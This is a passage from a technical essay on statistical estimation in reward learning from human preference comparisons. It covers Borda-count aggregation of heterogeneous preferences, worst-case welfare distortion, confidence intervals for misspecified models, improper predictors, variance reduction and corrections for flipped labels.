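*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three responses. One third of users strongly favour long summaries, one third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly favour medium length. The mean utilities are 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3 per cent of the time, so the fit ranks them first by about 0.013. A Bradley–Terry model also reproduces all three probabilities exactly here, so a perfect fit to the data would not reveal that the ranking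 disagrees with mean utility.

### Why the fitted order follows the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting combines conflicting preferences by Borda count, ranking responses by their average probability of beating the others. The conflict can come from hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions that person followed. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score for each response that can be set independently of the rest.

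The reason is that the fit matches each response's predicted wins to its expected wins. A response with score s is predicted to win a total of Σ_c σ(s − score of c) comparisons against opponents c. This total rises with s, and when sampling is uniform it is the same function for every response, so a response with more expected wins must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores to make sure a minimum exists, but this doesn't change the order.

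The Borda count, an old voting rule, can overrule a majority. Suppose A beats B 51 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 90 per cent of the time. A wins most of its comparisons with each opponent, but its average win rate is 55.5 per cent and B's is 69.5 per cent, so the fit ranks B first.

If each person always picks the response with the higher utility for them, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. It therefore doesn't reflect how much people care. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer other content, so the fit ranks the grant information low, although it matters greatly to the minority who need it.

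They also prove that the order does match average utility if each response's utility varies across people in the same way around its own mean, independently of the other responses. Divisive responses break this condition because their utilities vary more than those of bland ones. In general, no method can recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two-group example shows why for a single pair. A population in which everyone favours A by 0.118 units would also choose A 52.9 per cent of the time, so single labels from anonymous people cannot distinguish it from the divided population.

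Some loss of intensity may be desirable, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Averaging utilities also assumes that choices reveal strength of feeling on a common scale. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models in which each annotator has a reliability β and chooses with probability σ(β × utility difference). An annotator with β = 3 and a difference of 2 then chooses just like one with β = 1 and a difference of 6. The smaller group in the example may care three times as much as the larger one, or may just answer more consistently. In the second case, the mean utility difference would be 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, and the fit would have the right sign.

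### Hidden criteria in real data

The HH-RLHF dataset is a real example of hidden context. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25 per cent for the model trained on both.

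Their proposed remedy fits a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score. In one version, the visible text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the combined data. This drop showed that the method could detect the conflict without data on which criterion each annotator used. In another version, ranking responses pessimistically, by the lowest percentile of the fitted distribution, reduced the share of harmful choices to 13 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary combined model.

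### Changing the comparisons changes the target

The Borda result extends to non-uniform sampling if the developer draws both responses independently from the same distribution. Each opponent then counts in proportion to how often it appears. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large groups and three responses, in which raising the third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Such a small change is enough because those two responses are almost tied in Borda count, although their mean utilities are 4.5 and 5.

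Shirali and colleagues found a similar result using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as the responses and estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and others. With uniform sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda count, while the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner. They selected the question to illustrate the problem, so the example shows that such reversals can occur with real opinions, but not how common they are.

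### How much average welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the worst case. In its model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers one response to another with probability σ(β × utility difference), where β is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces with unlimited data, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

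If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

when there are many responses. At β = 5, where users with the largest possible utility difference choose their favourite 99.3 per cent of the time, this is about 2.5. The proof hides one valuable response among many others. For instance, let 4.8 per cent of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.02. Every pair then splits 50–50, so nothing in the labels distinguishes A, although its average utility is 0.048 and that of the others is 0.019.

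Choosing the response with the highest fitted score has a distortion of at most the square of this expression, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, the distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues note that the same bounds apply to leaderboards that rank language models with a Bradley–Terry fit, so the top model could be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

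The guarantee gets much worse when a penalty keeps the trained language model close to its original version. Distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The construction of Gölz and colleagues combines disagreement with poor coverage, and simple numbers at β = 5 show how it works:

| Response | Value to 97% of people | Value to 3% of people | Average utility | Share of wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
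| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | |

In a direct comparison, A would beat B 71 per cent of the time. But if almost all comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B reflect how each does against C, and B comes out ahead. This would be harmless if the language model could produce C. If the original model almost never writes C, however, the penalty leaves a choice between A and B, and the fitted scores favour B, whose average utility is less than a sixth of A's. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large it can be when the compared responses come from the original model, which would be the more favourable case.

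One alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which uses pairwise win rates instead of reducing preferences to scores. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, with or without the penalty. In the three-way cycle, it would give A, B and C equal probability under either sampling design, because it uses each pair's win rate regardless of how often the pair occurs. But it needs a reliable win rate for every pair, including those that annotators rarely compare.

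### Information about annotators changes what can be estimated

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps distinguish populations that look identical in anonymous data. In the two-group example, suppose each person judges the same pair twice, with independent errors. Both answers would favour A for 46.5 per cent of people, compared with 28.0 per cent if everyone had the same 52.9 per cent chance of choosing A. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same user to correct approximately for disagreement.

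Even when every type of user labels each pair, methods that train the language model directly on comparisons have limits. In this setting, a loss function can converge to the policy with the highest average utility using only the pairs on which all types agree. One paper proves that no loss function that converges to this policy can use the other pairs, and suggests training a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation and storage.

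The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes personalised reward models that take information about the annotator as an extra input. These models can estimate different rewards for different people, but a developer who wants a single policy still has to combine those rewards. The survey lists average, subgroup, personal and robust utilities as possible targets, and treats the choice among them as an open problem for statisticians.

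### When the best-fitting reward is good enough

A misspecified model still predicts preference probabilities accurately on pairs drawn like the training data if the remaining divergence is small. The mean squared error in those probabilities is at most half the average divergence in nats, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the root-mean-square error to about 7 percentage points.

A small divergence also limits serious ranking errors. If a model ranks a pair against an 80 per cent majority, its divergence on that pair is at least 0.19 nats, so with an average divergence of 0.01 nats, such errors can affect at most about 5 per cent of comparisons. For a 60 per cent majority, the minimum is only 0.02 nats, so the same average could allow errors in up to half of comparisons. To estimate the divergence, a developer needs several labels for the same pair, because with only one, a poor prediction could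 be due to either the model or an unusual annotator.

The fitted ranking can be right even when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the response that the majority prefers in each pair also does at least as well against every third response, so it has the higher Borda count. If the conditions of the Borda theorem also hold, the fitted scores put every pair in the majority's order. Fang and colleagues call this form of transitivity restrictive, but they describe ranking by counting wins directly as computationally efficient and robust.

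These guarantees apply to the distribution of pairs used for the fit. In the uneven cycle, the average divergence is 0.085 nats on the training distribution. With the same scores, it rises to 0.26 nats when all three pairs are equally common, which is worse than predicting 0.5 for every pair.

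## Which rates survive when the model is wrong?

When the target is the best-fitting reward, most of the classical rates hold even if the model is wrong. The estimate converges to that reward, the error in its weights shrinks like 1/√n, and its excess risk eventually falls like 1/n. But the usual confidence intervals can be far too narrow, and the number of comparisons needed before the 1/n rate begins may grow exponentially with the range of the scores. These results assume a linear reward and independent comparisons from a stable population of prompts, responses and annotators.

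### The estimate still converges at the usual rate

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Halbert White, 1982), the standard reference, shows that the maximum likelihood estimate of a wrong model still converges to a well-defined limit, which may not be the quantity the analyst wants. For a reward model, the limit is the best-fitting reward if the expected loss has a single minimum at finite weights.

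In a simple example, a reward model has one feature, the number of sources that a response cites. In 90 per cent of comparisons, one response cites one more source, and people prefer it 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent, one response cites five more sources, and people prefer it only 60 per cent of the time because the extra sources clutter it. Fitting the one-source comparisons alone gives a weight of 2.20, fitting the five-source comparisons alone gives 0.08, and fitting them all together gives 0.79. With a weight of 0.79, the model predicts that the response with more sources wins 69 per cent of the one-source comparisons and 98 per cent of the five-source comparisons.

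Zhu and colleagues' proof for the well-specified case relies on the label errors having mean zero for every pair. That condition fails here, because the prediction is 21 percentage points too low for one-source leads and 38 points too high for five-source leads. But at the best fit, the errors cancel across pairs when we multiply them by the feature difference and weight them by each kind of pair's share, since 0.9 × 1 × 0.212 and 0.1 × 5 × 0.381 are both 0.19. The slope of the empirical loss at the best fit is therefore still an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it shrinks like 1/√n.

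This cancellation depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the labels. If a sample happens to contain too many five-source comparisons, the estimated weight will tend to be too low. If the model were correct, this imbalance would not bias the estimate.

### The usual confidence intervals fail

In large samples, the estimate is approximately normal around the best fit. Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, review this classical result, which gives the estimate the covariance

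H⁻¹SH⁻¹/n.

This is the same sandwich covariance as for averaged gradient descent, with H the curvature and S the covariance of the gradient on a single comparison. The usual intervals instead use H⁻¹/n, the inverse of the Fisher information. That formula is correct only if S = H, which generally fails under misspecification.

To see how it fails, write ω for the true preference probability of a pair and p for the fitted one. S is the mean of (t − p)²zzᵀ, and H is the mean of p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Averaging over the label t and subtracting gives

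S − H = mean of (ω − p)(1 − 2p)zzᵀ.

If A is the response with the higher fitted score in each pair, p is above 0.5. When the model is overconfident about a pair, ω is below p, so both factors are negative and the pair adds more to S than to H. Overconfidence therefore makes the usual intervals too narrow, and underconfidence makes them too wide. The example contains both, but the overconfident predictions outweigh the underconfident ones because a five-source lead has a squared feature difference of 25.

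| | Usual formula | Sandwich formula |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimated weight | 4.2/n | 19.0/n |
| Standard error at 10,000 comparisons | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| Half-width of a 95 per cent interval | 0.040 | 0.085 |
| How often the interval contains 0.79 | 64% | 95% |

White's paper shows that the standard significance tests are also invalid under misspecification, and gives valid replacements. An analyst can estimate the sandwich covariance from the same data, using the squared prediction errors for S and the fitted probabilities for H. The resulting interval is valid for the best-fitting weight, 0.79, but this weight doesn't describe how people react to either one extra source or five.

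A large difference between the estimates of S and H is evidence of misspecification, but the model can also be wrong when they are close. In the preference cycle with equal sampling, every fitted probability is 0.5, so the factor 1 − 2p is zero and S equals H. The usual intervals are then valid in large samples, even though every fitted probability is wrong by 30 percentage points.

### Excess risk depends on an effective dimension

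When the model is correct and has d features, the average excess risk in large samples is d/(2n). In general it is d_eff/(2n), where the effective dimension d_eff is the trace of H⁻¹S, which equals d when S = H. In the example, the model has one feature but d_eff is 4.5, so reaching a given excess risk takes 4.5 times as many comparisons as d/(2n) implies.

Ostrovskii and Bach prove a version of this result for finite n that does not require the Bradley–Terry model to hold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most a constant times d_eff log(e/δ)/n, once n is large enough. They assume independent observations and positive curvature in every direction at the minimum. The feature differences and the gradients at the minimum must also have light tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution.

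The required n depends on ρ, the largest ratio, over all directions, of the mean squared feature difference to the curvature. For the logistic loss ρ is at least 4, and in the example it is 14. The first version of the theorem needs n of order ρ × d × d_eff. If the light-tail condition also holds in a neighbourhood of the minimum, n only has to exceed the larger of ρ × d_eff and d log d, up to constants and logarithmic factors in 1/δ. With d and d_eff both 4,096 and ρ = 10, this stronger assumption reduces the requirement from about 170 million comparisons to about 41,000, ignoring constants.

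The size of ρ also limits the effective dimension d_eff, which is at most ρd because (t − p)² never exceeds 1. Ostrovskii and Bach show that, for normally distributed feature differences, ρ grows no faster than the cube of the root-mean-square score gap. In the worst case, though, ρ grows exponentially with the largest gap, because p(1 − p) is about e^(−g) for a pair with a large gap g.

### When excess risk falls only like 1/√n

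Let G be the largest score gap that the permitted weights can produce, n the number of comparisons and d the number of features. Gradient descent guarantees an excess risk of order G/√n, however low the curvature is. Methods that exploit the curvature of the logistic loss guarantee about d e^G/n, which falls faster as n grows but has a much larger constant factor. With d = 100, n = 100,000 and G = 10, these expressions are about 0.03 and 22, so the faster rate gives no useful guarantee at that sample size.

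Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, proved that the rate researchers had hoped for, 1/n with a constant that grows only polynomially with G, is impossible in general. For every algorithm that returns a single vector of weights, and every n up to order e^G, some distribution of comparisons makes the expected excess risk at least of order √(G/n) if there are two or more features, and (G/n)^(2/3) if there is one.

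The proof for one feature uses two datasets that are hard to tell apart. In nearly all comparisons, the responses' feature values differ slightly and the response with the higher value wins, which pushes the weight up a little. In the few others, the values differ a lot and the response with the lower value wins, which pushes the weight down sharply. With G = 10, these rare comparisons might make up 0.4 per cent of one dataset and 0.6 per cent of the other. The best weight is close to its upper limit in the first dataset but at most about half that limit in the second. To achieve a low excess risk on both, an algorithm has to distinguish them, which takes more comparisons than a 1/n rate would allow. With two features, a third type of pair can keep the best weights in a region where the loss is almost linear, which leads to the even slower √(G/n) rate.

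The lower bound is consistent with the d_eff/(2n) formula, which applies to a fixed distribution once n is large enough. But the slow regime can last until n is of order e^G, about 22,000 for G = 10 and 490 million for G = 20.

The datasets in the proof are also far from a Bradley–Terry model, because a small lead always wins and a large lead always loses. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) notes that the bound relies on misspecification, and the size of the weights has a very different effect when the model is correct. Ostrovskii and Bach add that ρ is usually much smaller than in such adversarial cases. A developer therefore can't assume the slow rate applies to a particular preference dataset, but can't rule it out from the form of the loss either.

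### Predictions from outside the model class

Hazan and colleagues' lower bound does not apply to improper predictors, which lie outside the model class. In *Logistic Regression*, Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) avoid the exponential constant by averaging the predicted probabilities of many weight vectors. Iterate averaging, by contrast, averages the weights, so it returns another linear reward.

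The algorithm starts with a uniform distribution over the permitted weights. After each comparison, it multiplies the density at each weight vector by the probability that vector assigned to the observed label. It then predicts the next label by averaging the vectors' predicted probabilities over the updated distribution. This is a form of Bayesian model averaging, but the guarantee doesn't require the Bayesian model to be true.

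The argument is easiest to follow with N candidate weight vectors:

1. Multiplying the algorithm's predictions over all n labels gives the average, across candidates, of the probability that each candidate gave to the whole sequence.
2. This average is at least 1/N times the probability from the best candidate.
3. Taking negative logarithms, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most log N.

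A grid fine enough to approximate all the permitted weights has log N of order d log(Gn), so the range G enters only through a logarithm and the curvature does not enter at all. For independent comparisons with bounded features, Foster and colleagues use this to get an excess risk of order d log(Gn)/n with high probability, whatever process produces the labels. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but they say it is not practical.

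Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, replace the averaging with two ordinary logistic regressions. To predict a new comparison, their method adds it to the data with the label "A wins" and fits the model, then does the same with "B wins" instead. It takes the probability each fit gives to its own added label and rescales the two so they sum to 1.

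For example, suppose A has won all 100 comparisons with B. Refitting with one more win for B gives B a probability of 1/101, and refitting with one more win for A instead gives A a probability of 1. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives B a probability of 1/102. B's ordinary maximum likelihood estimate would be zero, so the loss would be infinite if B ever won.

With a suitable penalty on large weights, the excess risk of this method is of order (d + G²)/n. The proof requires independent comparisons and bounded feature differences, but no condition on the labels. For G = 10 and n = 100,000 comparisons, (d + G²)/n is 0.002 with d = 100 features, compared with 0.03 for G/√n. With 4,096 features it is 0.04, and it falls below G/√n only above about 176,000 comparisons. These figures ignore constants.

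*Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) gives a related method for labels that arrive one at a time. Before each label arrives, the method adds both possible outcomes of the comparison to a single fit. This helps most when the earlier fit is confidently wrong, where the curvature is lowest. The outcome that then occurs is already in the new fit and corrects it, while the other outcome has little effect because the earlier fit already gave it high probability.

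An improper predictor may not correspond to any reward. Suppose it averages the probabilities predicted by θ = 0 and θ = 5. A feature lead of 1 then has log odds of 1.08, and a lead of 2 has log odds of 1.10. If the log odds were differences in scores, a lead of 2 would have log odds of 2.16, twice those for a lead of 1. Such a predictor can forecast comparisons well, but it does not provide the single score per response that standard training methods maximise.

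### Regression on pairs keeps the classical guarantees

All the excess-risk guarantees above compare a predictor with the best-fitting reward, which may predict badly. A developer can instead estimate the preference probability of each pair directly. In a stable population, this probability is fixed even if no reward could produce it, and the labels equal it plus mean-zero noise. Predicting the label from the pair is therefore ordinary regression, and the classical guarantees for regression hold even if people disagree or their preferences form cycles.

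Nonparametric regression assumes only that the unknown function is smooth. The cost of this generality depends on the number of inputs. Suppose that the function has smoothness 2, meaning roughly two bounded derivatives, and that we estimate it at each point by fitting a straight line, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, to the observations within distance h. The calculation for m inputs has three steps:

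1. The linear fit misses the function's curvature by an amount of order h², so its squared bias is of order h⁴.
2. A neighbourhood of radius h contains about nh^m observations, so the variance is of order 1/(nh^m).
3. Setting the squared bias equal to the variance gives h = n^(−1/(4+m)) and a squared error of order n^(−4/(4+m)).

With four features per response, a general function of the pair has eight inputs, so its squared error falls like n^(−1/3). The same calculation gives n^(−1/2) for a reward function, which has only four inputs. It doesn't apply directly to rewards, because the labels depend on differences in scores, but Sun and colleagues' theorem for neural networks gives the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, when α = 1.

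| Features per response | Squared error, reward function | Squared error, function of the pair | Comparisons needed to cut the error tenfold, reward function | Comparisons needed to cut the error tenfold, function of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/2) | 32 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) | 100 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 10 | n^(−2/7) | n^(−1/6) | 3,200 times as many | 1 million times as many |

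The n^(−1/3) rate relies on independent comparisons. For comparisons in an arbitrary order, Foster and colleagues' general bound on average regret falls as n^(−1/2) with four inputs, but only as n^(−1/4) with eight.

A misspecified reward model's predictions converge faster than the general function's, but to the wrong probabilities. Suppose that, with four features, the best-fitting reward has a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points, or a squared error of 0.01. Ignoring constants, its total squared error is 0.01 + n^(−1/2), while the general function's is n^(−1/3). The general function becomes more accurate only above about 700,000 comparisons.

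A general preference function also needs comparisons that cover more pairs of responses. It doesn't give each response a score, so comparing A and B with C doesn't determine how A compares with B, and annotators have to compare pairs similar to A and B. When preferences form a cycle, even perfect pairwise probabilities don't identify a best response, so the developer still needs a rule for choosing one.

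A middle option is to add a limited set of terms to ordinary logistic regression. These terms have the form aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th features of responses A and B. They change sign when the responses swap places, as the log odds must. They can represent cycles, and the weights still converge at the 1/√n rate. The number of extra terms grows from six with four features to about 8.4 million with 4,096.

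### Using a reward-free model to estimate a reward

A developer may still want a reward, because standard training methods maximise one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible preference model to estimate the best-fitting reward more precisely. Its method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), reduces the error caused by an unrepresentative mix of pairs in the sample.

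To find the size of this error, split the gradient covariance:

S = mean of ω(1 − ω)zzᵀ + mean of (ω − p)²zzᵀ.

The ω(1 − ω) term is label noise, which would remain even if the sample had exactly the right mix of pairs. The (ω − p)² term comes from the random choice of pairs and is zero if the model is correct. In the example with cited sources, this second term accounts for 37 per cent of S.

Developers often know the reference policy, the language model that generated the responses, so they can use it to generate as many unlabelled pairs as they like. Ye and colleagues first train an auxiliary model on the human labels. This model can be reward-free, meaning that it predicts preferences without giving each response a score. They then fit the reward by minimising

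loss on the human labels
− expected loss on the same pairs, with labels from the auxiliary model
+ expected loss on new pairs from the reference policy, with labels from the auxiliary model.

If the reference policy is correct, the two auxiliary terms have the same mean, so they cancel on average and leave the target unchanged. If the auxiliary model is also accurate, subtracting its expected loss on the sampled pairs removes the error caused by choosing responses at random, but not the label noise or any variation between prompts. In the example, if every prompt has the same mix of one-source and five-source leads, the variance of the weight falls from 19.0/n to 11.9/n, the same reduction as collecting 59 per cent more comparisons.

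The theorem requires a known reference policy, several regularity conditions and an auxiliary model whose error goes to zero as n grows. VRPO gives no large-sample gain if the reward model is correct, or if the reference policy always gives the same response to a prompt. Ye and colleagues divide the trained policy's shortfall in expected reward into a part due to misspecification and a part due to estimation error, and VRPO reduces only the second part. In the example, it gives a more precise estimate of 0.79.

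If the reference policy is wrong, the auxiliary terms may no longer cancel, but the estimate still converges to the true reward if the reward model and the auxiliary model are both correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related algorithm that is consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on the HH-RLHF data. A GPT model acting as judge preferred VRPO's responses to those from Direct Preference Optimization in 78 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the sampling temperature. It preferred them in 53 to 64 per cent of cases against the strongest competing method, which adapts Direct Preference Optimization to noisy labels. As the theory would suggest, the gains were smaller on a summarisation dataset for which only an approximate reference policy was available.

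The VRPO paper attributes the improvement mainly to lower variance. However, its tests compared finished language models and did not measure how much the estimates varied across repeated samples. VRPO also trains on extra generated responses with labels from a more flexible model, which could improve the result in other ways. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the method works than that lower variance is the main reason.

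## What do wrong labels and correlated annotators cost?

Collecting more comparisons averages out the randomness in people's choices and their random mistakes, but not errors that many annotators share. To recover the true score gaps, the developer also has to know how common the random mistakes are. Labels from the same annotator tend to resemble each other, so a large dataset can contain much less information than the same number of independent labels would.

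The Bradley–Terry model treats labels as random. If A beats B with probability 0.9, about one label in ten favours B, and the fit needs those labels to estimate the gap between their rewards. A mistake is a label that differs from the annotator's own choice, for example because of a misclick. An error is shared if it pushes many labels the same way, as when most annotators overlook the same false claim. Disagreement over values is not an error, but it can look like one in the data.

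### Random flips shrink the score gaps

Suppose mistakes reverse each label with probability ε, whatever the prompt and responses. If A's true win probability is p, its recorded win probability is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

At a flip rate of 0.2, a true preference probability of 0.9 appears as 0.74, and the fitted gap converges to 1.05 instead of 2.20. For a single pair, the fitted gap converges to at most 1.39, because even a response that everyone prefers wins only 80 per cent of the recorded comparisons.

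A developer who knows ε can solve the equation for p and recover the true gap, but this magnifies the sampling noise. The last column of the table shows the factor by which the developer must then increase the number of labels to match the precision of clean labels.

| True probability | Recorded probability | True gap | Fitted gap | Labels needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
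| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 46 |

For nearly equal responses, the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε)², or about 2.8 at ε = 0.2. It is much larger for lopsided pairs. At p = 0.99, B wins about 206 of 1,000 recorded comparisons, but 198 of those are labeling mistakes, so the estimate of the gap depends on the other eight.

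Random flips can also make a well-specified model misspecified. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with a true probability of 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between A and C is then 4.39. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduces that gap to 1.34, but the recorded A–B and B–C gaps add up to 2.09, so no set of scores reproduces all three. The fitted ranking can still be right. If each response has its own score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks responses by their Borda counts, and flipping every label at the same rate does not change that order.

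Wrong labels can change the order in which the fitted reward ranks responses if they are more common on some pairs than on others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies annotators whose limited attention weakens the effect of a reward difference on their choices. For nearly equal responses, a flip rate of ε has the same effect as multiplying the gap by 1 − 2ε, so one of Xing's examples also works with flips. Let A, B and C have true scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Annotators make no mistakes on B against C, but they flip 40 per cent of labels on A against B and 45 per cent on A against C, perhaps because A's advantage is hard to check. The recorded gaps are then about 0.04 for A over both B and C, and 0.20 for B over C. The majority label is correct for every pair, but if all three pairs are sampled equally often, the best-fitting reward puts B above A by about 0.03.

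### A loss that corrects for flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, construct a loss whose average over random flips equals the loss on the clean label. Write L for the logistic loss on the recorded label and L′ for the loss on the opposite label, and look for a combination uL + vL′. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the average equals the clean loss if

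(1 − ε)u + εv = 1 and εu + (1 − ε)v = 0.

Solving these equations gives

corrected loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, this is 4/3 of the loss on the recorded label minus 1/3 of the loss on the opposite one. It has the same effect on the gradient update as replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 1.33 and −0.33. If A wins 74 per cent of recorded comparisons, the new labels average 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.90, which is the true probability.

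The paper develops this loss for Direct Preference Optimization and notes that it also works for reward models. For scores that are linear in fixed features, the error bound is of order

(1/(γ(1 − 2ε))) √(d/n),

where γ is again the lowest curvature factor over the permitted score gaps. This is Zhu and colleagues' bound for clean labels multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε). Keeping the bound the same therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

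These factors compare two upper bounds, and the table shows that the actual harm can be greater. Flipped labels add noise even to lopsided pairs, so the standard error of a large gap t grows like e^t, as 1/γ does, instead of e^(t/2).

The corrected loss also has no minimum on some datasets. If a pair appears only once and its scores are unconstrained, widening the gap between them lowers the corrected loss without limit, because fitting a label of 1.33 would require a probability above 1. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theorem by bounding the weights. A flexible neural network would need a penalty or early stopping.

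Another option is to keep the recorded labels and change the prediction to ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(gap). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the expected value of this loss is lowest at the true reward, because that reward then predicts the recorded labels correctly. This is true even though the loss does not average to the clean one, which is Chowdhury and colleagues' objection to it. It is a stronger objection that the loss is not convex and that, under misspecification, the fitted reward can converge to something other than the best fit to clean labels. The expected value of the corrected loss is still lowest at that best fit.

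Label smoothing, a common heuristic, replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, which moves the target in the wrong direction. In the example, the smoothed labels average 0.64, which reduces the fitted gap from 1.05 to 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a task in which GPT-2 Large, a small language model, completes film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs and flipped each label with probability 0.4. The table shows the mean reward of the generated reviews.

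| Method | Ordinary loss, clean labels | Ordinary loss, flipped labels | Label smoothing, flipped labels | Corrected loss, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best on flipped labels with both methods. The test suits this loss because the flips were random and equally likely for every pair. Label smoothing helped the reward model even though it shrinks the gaps, so bias in the gaps does not alone determine how well the final language model performs.

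### How common are mistakes?

The theorem requires a known flip rate, and using a wrong one can cause a large error. In the example with a recorded probability of 0.74, the true rate is 0.2 and the true gap is 2.20. Assuming a rate of 0.1 gives a gap of 1.39, and assuming 0.25 gives 3.89, so overestimating the rate by 0.05 causes a larger error than underestimating it by 0.1. Assuming a rate above 0.26 gives an implied probability greater than 1.

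Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, but the held-out labels contain mistakes too. If the developer judges each candidate rate by ordinary logistic loss on those labels, a model that reproduces the mistakes tends to score best.

The agreement rate between annotators alone cannot distinguish mistakes from chance or from differences in values. If two annotators would always agree if they made no mistakes, and each independently mislabels 20 per cent of comparisons, they give the same label 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. Two annotators who make no mistakes but each independently choose A with probability 0.8 also agree 68 per cent of the time.

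Measured agreement between annotators can be low. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) collected 800 ratings of 50 items from 80 people and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Alpha is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It does not give a flip rate here, because the items were not pairwise comparisons and the participants considered most of them matters of opinion or values. For balanced two-way labels in which every disagreement comes from a random flip, alpha equals (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so an alpha of 0.21 would imply a flip rate of about 0.27.

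*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimate that 25 to 30 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of real human preferences, are noisy. If all this noise were random flips, pairs of nearly equal responses would need 4 to 6 times as many labels. But the estimate does not establish that the flips are random, and HH-RLHF also mixes two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness.

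### Rankings can survive many random flips

A developer who only needs the reward model to rank responses correctly may not have to correct for flipped labels. At the start of training, when every predicted probability is 0.5, flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 0.2, the first step is on average 40 per cent shorter than with clean labels but points in the same direction.

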